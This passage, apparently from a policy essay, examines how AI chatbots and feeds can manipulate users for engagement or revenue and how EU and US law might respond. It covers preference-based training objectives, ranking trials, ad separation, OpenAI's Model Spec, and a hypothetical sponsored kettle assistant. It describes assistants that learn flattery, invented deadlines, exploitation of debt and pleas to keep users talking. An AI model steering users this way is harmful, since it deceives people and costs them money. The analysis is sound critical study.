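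| ParetoUD | Every version of the person must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | May permit only inaction |

Training a chatbot on ratings resembles final reward, because people judge an answer by the preferences they have after it has affected them. If flattery or an air of authority wins them over, training reinforces those tactics. Initial reward, which uses the preferences people started with, looks safer but can also encourage influence. Suppose Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. A system trained on initial reward would push him into it because his earlier self would have approved.

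ParetoUD comes closest to a guarantee. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every θ

where π is the system's policy, θ a state of mind that the person could reach, and EU the expected total score from someone in that state. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This is what economists call Pareto efficiency, and it stops the system from doing nothing when something better is available to everyone.

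Often no policy is better than inaction under this rule. The original Bob, from the earlier example about conspiracy theories, scores doing nothing at +10 a step and a push at −100. Over ten steps with a single push, his total is 9 × 10 − 100 = −10, while inaction would total 100. He therefore vetoes every policy that includes a push, which leaves only inaction. The rule protects Bob, but it also forbids the AI trainer from nudging Diana to exercise, because her scores are the same as his. Since every reachable state of mind has a veto, a gambler at his worst could block reminders that he would be grateful for the rest of the time.

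Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can't do anything that all versions of a person would accept, its designers should reconsider whether to build it. That is reasonable advice for a companion app designed to change how lonely people feel about it, but less convincing for a tutor or therapist, whose work is largely to help people change. The researchers doubt that a single correct objective exists, but note that people help one another acceptably without one.

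All eight objectives also rest on the assumption that the designers care only about the user's welfare. A company with shareholders also has reason to prefer the objectives that earn more money. If the company published which judgements it counts in training, outsiders could at least use the table to identify which kind of harm to look for.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A company can rely less on clicks by asking people what they would like to see and ranking posts accordingly. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults who use social media arrange their own news feeds, then compared those feeds with one ranked to maximise engagement. The feeds people arranged had less in common with the engagement feed than randomly ordered feeds did, so engagement ranking pushed some of what they wanted down the page.

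They didn't use this control to shut out opposing opinions. Their feeds contained about as much material from the other political side, and in interviews they said they wanted varied perspectives. But people arranging a feed for researchers may choose what they think they ought to read, and the study doesn't show that they would keep reading it. A record of what people think they ought to read is still useful in itself, and it resembles the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin want systems to collect.

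Researchers have also built tools that put such choices into practice on X. The browser extension *Alexandria* (2025) re-ranks a user's feed as they browse, using values they pick from a library. In interviews, users preferred the full library to a single set of values, and another 257 people took part in an experiment on how they used it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed side by side, one ranked by engagement and the other by a particular value, and tried to identify the one ranked by the value. Such tests matter because users can check that they are getting the ranking they asked for only if they can recognise it.

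The largest trial of alternative ranking tested goals that researchers had chosen. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 Americans a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Some participants kept the normal ranking, and the others each got one of five alternatives. These included moving compassionate or well-reasoned posts up the feed, moving insults and outrage down as well, and adding stories from reliable news sources.

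Across the five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. Because they tested ten main outcomes and report the fall in polarisation only at the usual 5% level of significance, the result needs repeating. Piccardi and colleagues had, however, found a similar effect on X.

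The change in ranking had only a small effect on engagement. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The result for X suggests that a platform's own ranking does not always maximise the time people spend there, so changing it need not reduce revenue. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The trial also couldn't show how publishers would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking.

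Participants reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds on average, mainly those whose feeds included extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Users who want to enjoy themselves might not choose either kind of feed.

The trial also replaced one kind of influence with another, since its designers set out to change how people feel about their political opponents and did so slightly. Such a feed no longer depends on outrage for clicks, but it would still need the publicity and consent discussed earlier. Ranking by each user's own considered judgement arguably respects autonomy more, but no trial of this size has tested it.

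Search companies face a similar choice about what to optimize. If an AI-written answer tells someone what they need to know, they leave without clicking on anything, which the industry calls good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a search engine's ranking that improved the click measures while the predicted rate of good abandonment fell. Another change worsened the click measures while the predicted rate rose. If the predictions were right, a team that looked only at clicks would have drawn the wrong conclusion both times.

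However, the researchers checked their measure of success against how often people came back to the search engine, and return visits are themselves a form of engagement. A service that people visit from habit would also do well on that test. A better check would be to ask people weeks later whether the service had helped them, though this costs more and produces less data.

Alternative ranking is the easiest of these measures for outsiders to verify. Researchers ran the trial on three platforms without the platforms' help, and they could use similar extensions to test whether a company's new feed matches what users asked for.

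### Keeping sponsors and memories out of the answer

The best evidence for separating advertising from answers comes from the book experiment, where most of the steering came from what the chatbot wrote and little from listing sponsored books first. A company can therefore remove most of this influence by keeping sponsors' aims out of the model's instructions, even if it still sells ad space around the answer.

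The separation has to cover training too. If the model that writes the answers is rewarded for sales or advertising clicks, it may learn to sell without being told to. The same can happen if managers always release the version that brings in the most advertising revenue.

OpenAI's advertising sales show that a company can earn large revenues while keeping ads separate from its AI's answers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much more it could charge to place ads inside the answers. Anthropic gives up advertising income altogether.

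OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn off advertisements in return for fewer messages a day. An outsider could therefore put the same questions to free accounts with and without advertisements and compare the answers. If the accounts with advertisements consistently gave answers more favourable to advertisers, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI had failed to keep advertising separate from answers. This test would not catch bias from training, because OpenAI trained the models for both groups in the same way.

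OpenAI also reported in March 2026 that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers are unbiased, because most of the book buyers who were steered never noticed.

Limiting what an assistant remembers is a less effective safeguard against persuasion, because personal data add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness and a chatbot can often identify vulnerable users from the conversation alone. Memory limits are more useful for stopping an agent from treating a sponsored hotel booking as the traveller's own preference on later trips, or from using a user's past admission of debt to sell them something.

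An assistant that didn't remember past conversations would mainly inconvenience users, who would have to explain their allergies or their work again each time. A company could reduce this inconvenience by keeping facts that users have asked it to remember and deleting what it has inferred about their weaknesses. ChatGPT's settings already let people stop their past chats and memory from shaping the advertisements they see. Users can check whether an assistant still mentions something they deleted, but only someone with access to the company's systems can confirm that the data are gone.

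### Rules that developers publish

Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to not allowing its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Another rule, which neither users nor businesses can override, bars a model from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In one example, someone on the free plan asks about upgrading and mentions that money is tight. The model should compare the plans and explain that the free one may be enough.

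OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This directly addresses the incentive to build chatbots that keep users talking, but OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and almost any company could argue that its users benefit from staying.

The ban on upselling applies only to the companies that make language models. The Model Spec gives businesses that use the models broad latitude. For example, an assistant should comply if a shop tells it not to mention competitors and to steer customers towards the shop's own products. This is ordinary salesmanship, and a total ban would make the models useless to shops. But with the same permission, an airline could end up with an assistant that uses a customer's money troubles to sell a voucher. The general commitment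 against manipulation may rule this out, but the shop example doesn't show where salesmanship becomes manipulation.

OpenAI trusts that businesses with overly restrictive assistants will lose customers to competitors. This is a poor safeguard against steering that customers don't notice.

The rules also describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company says that training sometimes lags behind the rules or accidentally teaches behaviour that breaks them. Its public set of tests, Model Spec Evals, covers as many of the rules as possible with a few examples each. Such tests can catch a model that routinely pushes paid plans, but could easily miss one that manipulates 2% of its users. The rules apply only to the model, not to the rest of the product, which includes the choice of advertisements and much of the memory system.

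OpenAI revises the document regularly. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update of 18 August that clarified, among other things, how models should handle relationships with teenagers. Because the versions are public, readers can notice if a promise is weakened or removed.

Publishing rules is easy, but following them can reduce a developer's sales, since businesses may prefer a model that sells harder. Outsiders can test how a model behaves, as Jiang and colleagues did with sales goals, which two OpenAI models followed to very different degrees. Google DeepMind's experiments are another useful example because they measured effects on people as well as tactics. Neither kind of test can confirm a company's promise about what it optimises for, which would require access to the rewards used in training and the measurements managers use to choose which model to release.

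## What the law forbids

A regulator or a court can order a company to hand over records it would never publish, including what it rewarded in training and what it measured before a release, but only if some law covers what the company did. Dramatic harms are fairly easy to fit into existing law, but commercial steering is harder to fit because it usually does little harm to each person.

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that advises two million customers a year. When a manufacturer pays, the assistant praises that manufacturer's kettle, finds small faults in the others and never mentions the payment. The sponsored kettle works, but it is slightly worse than a rival and costs $3 more. Hardly anyone notices, and together the customers lose about $6 million.

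### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act prohibits a short list of practices. The first two prohibitions, Article 5(1)(a) and (b), concern manipulation and have applied since February 2025. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets them, although courts have the final word. Under point (a), an authority has to show that someone marketed or used an AI system, and then show four things about it.

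**Technique.** The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases or weaknesses and need not be hidden. The ban also covers pressure that people are aware of but can't resist, which Susser and colleagues would call coercion.

**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. A minor influence is not enough. The distortion need not have happened yet if the evidence shows it is likely.

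**Impaired decision.** The distortion must appreciably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the Commission's view, to make an informed decision people must know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour.

**Significant harm.** The decision must cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

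The European Commission says the ban can apply whatever the provider intended, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude manipulation that nobody planned. It says a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they win approval from the people rating it, and cites the 2023 paper on manipulation by Carroll and colleagues among other works. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken appropriate steps to prevent harm. That defence would be hard to use for a company that never checked what its assistant had learned.

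The guidelines also allow the law to be applied to a chatbot that mistreats only a few users. Authorities normally ask how a practice would affect an average member of the group it targets, a test borrowed from consumer law. Where manipulation is highly personalised, they may instead look at its effect on particular individuals. If they do, a company whose chatbot behaves like the one Williams and colleagues trained could not defend it by pointing out that it treated 98% of its users well.

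Point (b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not list techniques or mention informed decisions, but the exploitation must still distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm. The airline assistant that used a customer's money troubles to persuade her to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund could plausibly qualify, if losing $270 would seriously harm her. Point (b) does not clearly cover loneliness or grief, which companion apps could exploit.

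National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both the developer of a model and a business that uses it can be liable. Developers are expected to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, and businesses not to bypass them.

The kettle assistant plausibly meets the first three conditions. It gives a misleading picture of the rivals, and the book experiment suggests that such a sales pitch can change many people's choices. It almost certainly fails the fourth, because $3 is not a significant loss to anyone. The European Commission counts scale as relevant, but it also says that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". On that reading, an authority can't add up two million trivial losses and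 treat the total as a serious harm.

### Vague terms and a high threshold

The Act defines neither the three kinds of technique nor "significant harm", so a company may not know whether its assistant breaks the law, and an authority may hesitate to bring a case it could lose. In its guidelines, the European Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines. If these vague terms are interpreted narrowly, they will tend to cover only extreme cases, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. The Commission does give one commercial example closer to ordinary practice, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages behaviour resembling addiction, potentially leading to serious harm.

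Supporters of the high threshold can reply that lesser harms should be handled under other laws, which the AI Act leaves in force. Technology companies have used a similar argument against further regulation. According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already deals with manipulative design.

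The reply is largely right about how consumer law applies to the kettle assistant. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers, whether or not they cause significant harm. An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise take. It doesn't have to find a customer who did. The EU's highest court has also held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. This matters because a chatbot can steer people without saying anything false.

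Hiding the commercial purpose of a message can itself be a misleading omission under the directive. A separate rule bans search results that don't disclose payments for a higher ranking. Lawyers could argue over whether a chatbot's reply is a search result, but the shop would probably lose on the omission alone.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online intermediaries, adds less. Its Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces where outside sellers trade. It does not cover a shop that sells only its own stock. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 also excludes any practice that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers.

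The DSA has been more useful to regulators against addictive design, because it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw a scheme in the EU that gave TikTok Lite users points for watching videos. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the main app's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. A preliminary finding sets out the case against a company, which can then reply or offer changes before any final decision.

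### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive dates from a market without an attention economy, influencer marketing or in-app purchases. A regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, whereas each state had to write the directive into its own law.

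That change would also let the Commission enforce the rules directly, rather than only coordinate national authorities in large consumer cases as it does now (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). Under the proposals, it could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, including the kettle shop. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 practices that the draft would prohibit in all circumstances, ten of them dark patterns. One of the prohibited practices is giving a false impression that goods are running out, which is close to what the shopping assistant did when it learned to invent deadlines.

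Another clause could matter more for chatbots that try to stop users from leaving. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". An authority could then challenge a companion chatbot's plea to stay without showing that the user bought anything. Under the draft, personal circumstances can also make someone vulnerable, so grief or sudden debt might count if it is grave enough to impair a person's judgement.

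This proposal includes specific rules on addictive design. It and the KIDS Act, a September 2026 proposal on children's online safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Adults would be able to switch off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights that this kind of protection leaves too much to users. The objection is reasonable, since most people leave default settings alone and those who most need the switch may be the least likely to use it.

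The most novel part of the Digital Fairness Act would cover software that can make contracts for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would first choose whether to approve every purchase, only some or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for approval, whatever the user had chosen. An agent funded by commissions would therefore have to ask each time, while one funded by subscriptions could buy on its own if the user allowed it. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, says that neither the DSA nor the AI Act regulates such agents.

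If the kettle assistant could also place orders, it would have to tell each customer about the manufacturer's payment and get their agreement before buying. This is stronger than the small "Sponsored" label that helped the book buyers so little, but customers still wouldn't learn what the assistant had left out about rival kettles. If the assistant only recommends kettles and customers place the orders themselves, the rule doesn't seem to apply, and an authority would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

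The draft is also weaker in places than the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment, which, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The draft's article on advertising only protects minors and restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which would apply a year after it enters into force. Under the planned timetable, all of it would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

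### The code of practice for large models

The AI Act places separate duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

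The code covers the risk that a model could strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, especially over long conversations in which people can't detect the influence. Developers must evaluate their models for this risk, decide in advance how much of it is acceptable, add safeguards and report to the EU's AI Office. The evaluation needs evidence like Google DeepMind's experiments, which measure a model's effects on people.

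The code could lead developers to build models that refuse to deceive customers on a shop's behalf. But it does not bind the shop, and a developer could reasonably conclude that manipulating customers into buying overpriced goods is not the kind of large-scale danger the code covers.

### Unfairness and deception in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's ban. Its main tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, including those that use AI.

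A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It has long treated advertising disguised as independent advice as deceptive, and in 2013 its staff told search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest. An assistant that presents a paid recommendation as its honest opinion fits this pattern well.

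A practice is unfair if it meets all three parts of a test:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

On the first part, American law differs sharply from the AI Act. The FTC's policy is that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so it could add up the customers' losses:

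2,000,000 × $3 = $6,000,000

The shop would contest the other two parts, so deception would be the simpler charge. The shop could argue that anyone can compare kettles on another website, and that sponsorship pays for a free assistant that saves people time. The first argument is weak if customers had no reason to suspect the advice. The second depends on whether the shop could have earned the same money from open advertising.

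Even if the FTC won, the shop might not lose much money. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court barred the legal method it had most often used to recover customers' money. The FTC can still get an order against the practice, and the shop can be fined if it breaks that order.

The FTC can also demand documents before it accuses anyone. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and the reported subjects are broader than manipulation.

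States have their own consumer laws, many of which allow fines for a first offence. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states sued on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reports that the October complaints accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, particularly for children, and allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. These cases rest mainly on the claim that ChatGPT didn't behave as OpenAI promised, so they would not establish that flattery or clinging is illegal in itself.

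Private suits over addictive platforms come closer to that question. Federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs have concentrated on features the companies designed, such as endless scrolling. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Thousands of similar claims were pending at the time. A verdict like this helps people with serious injuries, but the loss on a small purchase, such as a kettle, is too small to justify a trial.

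### Laws on companion chatbots

Some states have laws specifically for chatbots that act as friends or partners. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds protections for minors, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

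These laws address crises and users mistaking software for a person more than they address commercial manipulation. An early version of the California bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of increasing engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. A companion chatbot could therefore comply while telling an adult who is trying to leave that it has "one more thing" to say. Reminding users that a chatbot is an AI is also unlikely to weaken its influence much, as the experiments on flattering advice suggested.

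China's internet regulator took a more direct approach in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft would forbid providers from using emotional traps or algorithmic manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It would cover services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, which excludes ordinary shopping assistants. The American companion laws likewise exempt customer-service chatbots.

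### Proving the case against the shop

| Rule | What an authority must prove | Who holds the key evidence | Does it cover the kettle assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Technique, distorted behaviour, impaired decision, significant harm | Shop and model developer; customers can show their losses | Almost certainly not; the loss to each person is too small |
| EU consumer law | A misleading practice likely to change the average consumer's choice | Shop and manufacturer hold the contract; anyone can collect replies | Probably |
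| DSA, Article 25 | A manipulative interface on an online platform | Platform | No, unless outside sellers trade there |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | For agents that buy: a payment or conflict of interest without disclosure and approval | Shop and manufacturer | Yes, if the assistant can complete purchases; otherwise only under the general rules |
| FTC Act, deception | A misleading statement or omission that matters to the choice | Shop and manufacturer hold the contract; anyone can collect replies | Probably |
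| FTC Act, unfairness | Substantial injury, not avoidable and not outweighed by benefits | Shop holds sales records and test results | Arguably |
| Companion chatbot laws | Missing reminders or crisis procedures | Operator | No |

What the shop is doing is therefore probably illegal on both sides of the Atlantic, but it is hard to detect. Customers who don't know they paid too much won't complain. An investigator could pose as a shopper and record that the assistant keeps recommending one kettle, but the shop could reply that its assistant simply tends to recommend that kettle. The proof is in the contract with the manufacturer, the assistant's instructions and the shop's own comparisons of sales with and without the promotion. A regulator can demand all of these once it has grounds to open a case, and those grounds are more likely to come from a disgruntled employee or a rival manufacturer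 than from a customer.

The legal position is much less certain if nobody paid. Suppose the shop trained its assistant to increase profit, and the assistant learned by itself to play down the kettles with the lowest margins. There would be no sponsor to disclose and nothing unusual in the contract or instructions. Shops have always promoted their most profitable goods, and a seller generally has no duty to point out that another product is better value. If the shop had advertised its assistant as impartial, an authority could call that promise deceptive. If the shop had promised nothing and everything the assistant wrote was true, the authority would have to argue that mentioning drawbacks selectively is itself misleading. The EU's general ban on misleading practices might cover this, but no specific rule clearly applies. The most useful evidence would be the record of what the training rewarded,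 which none of these consumer laws requires the shop to keep.
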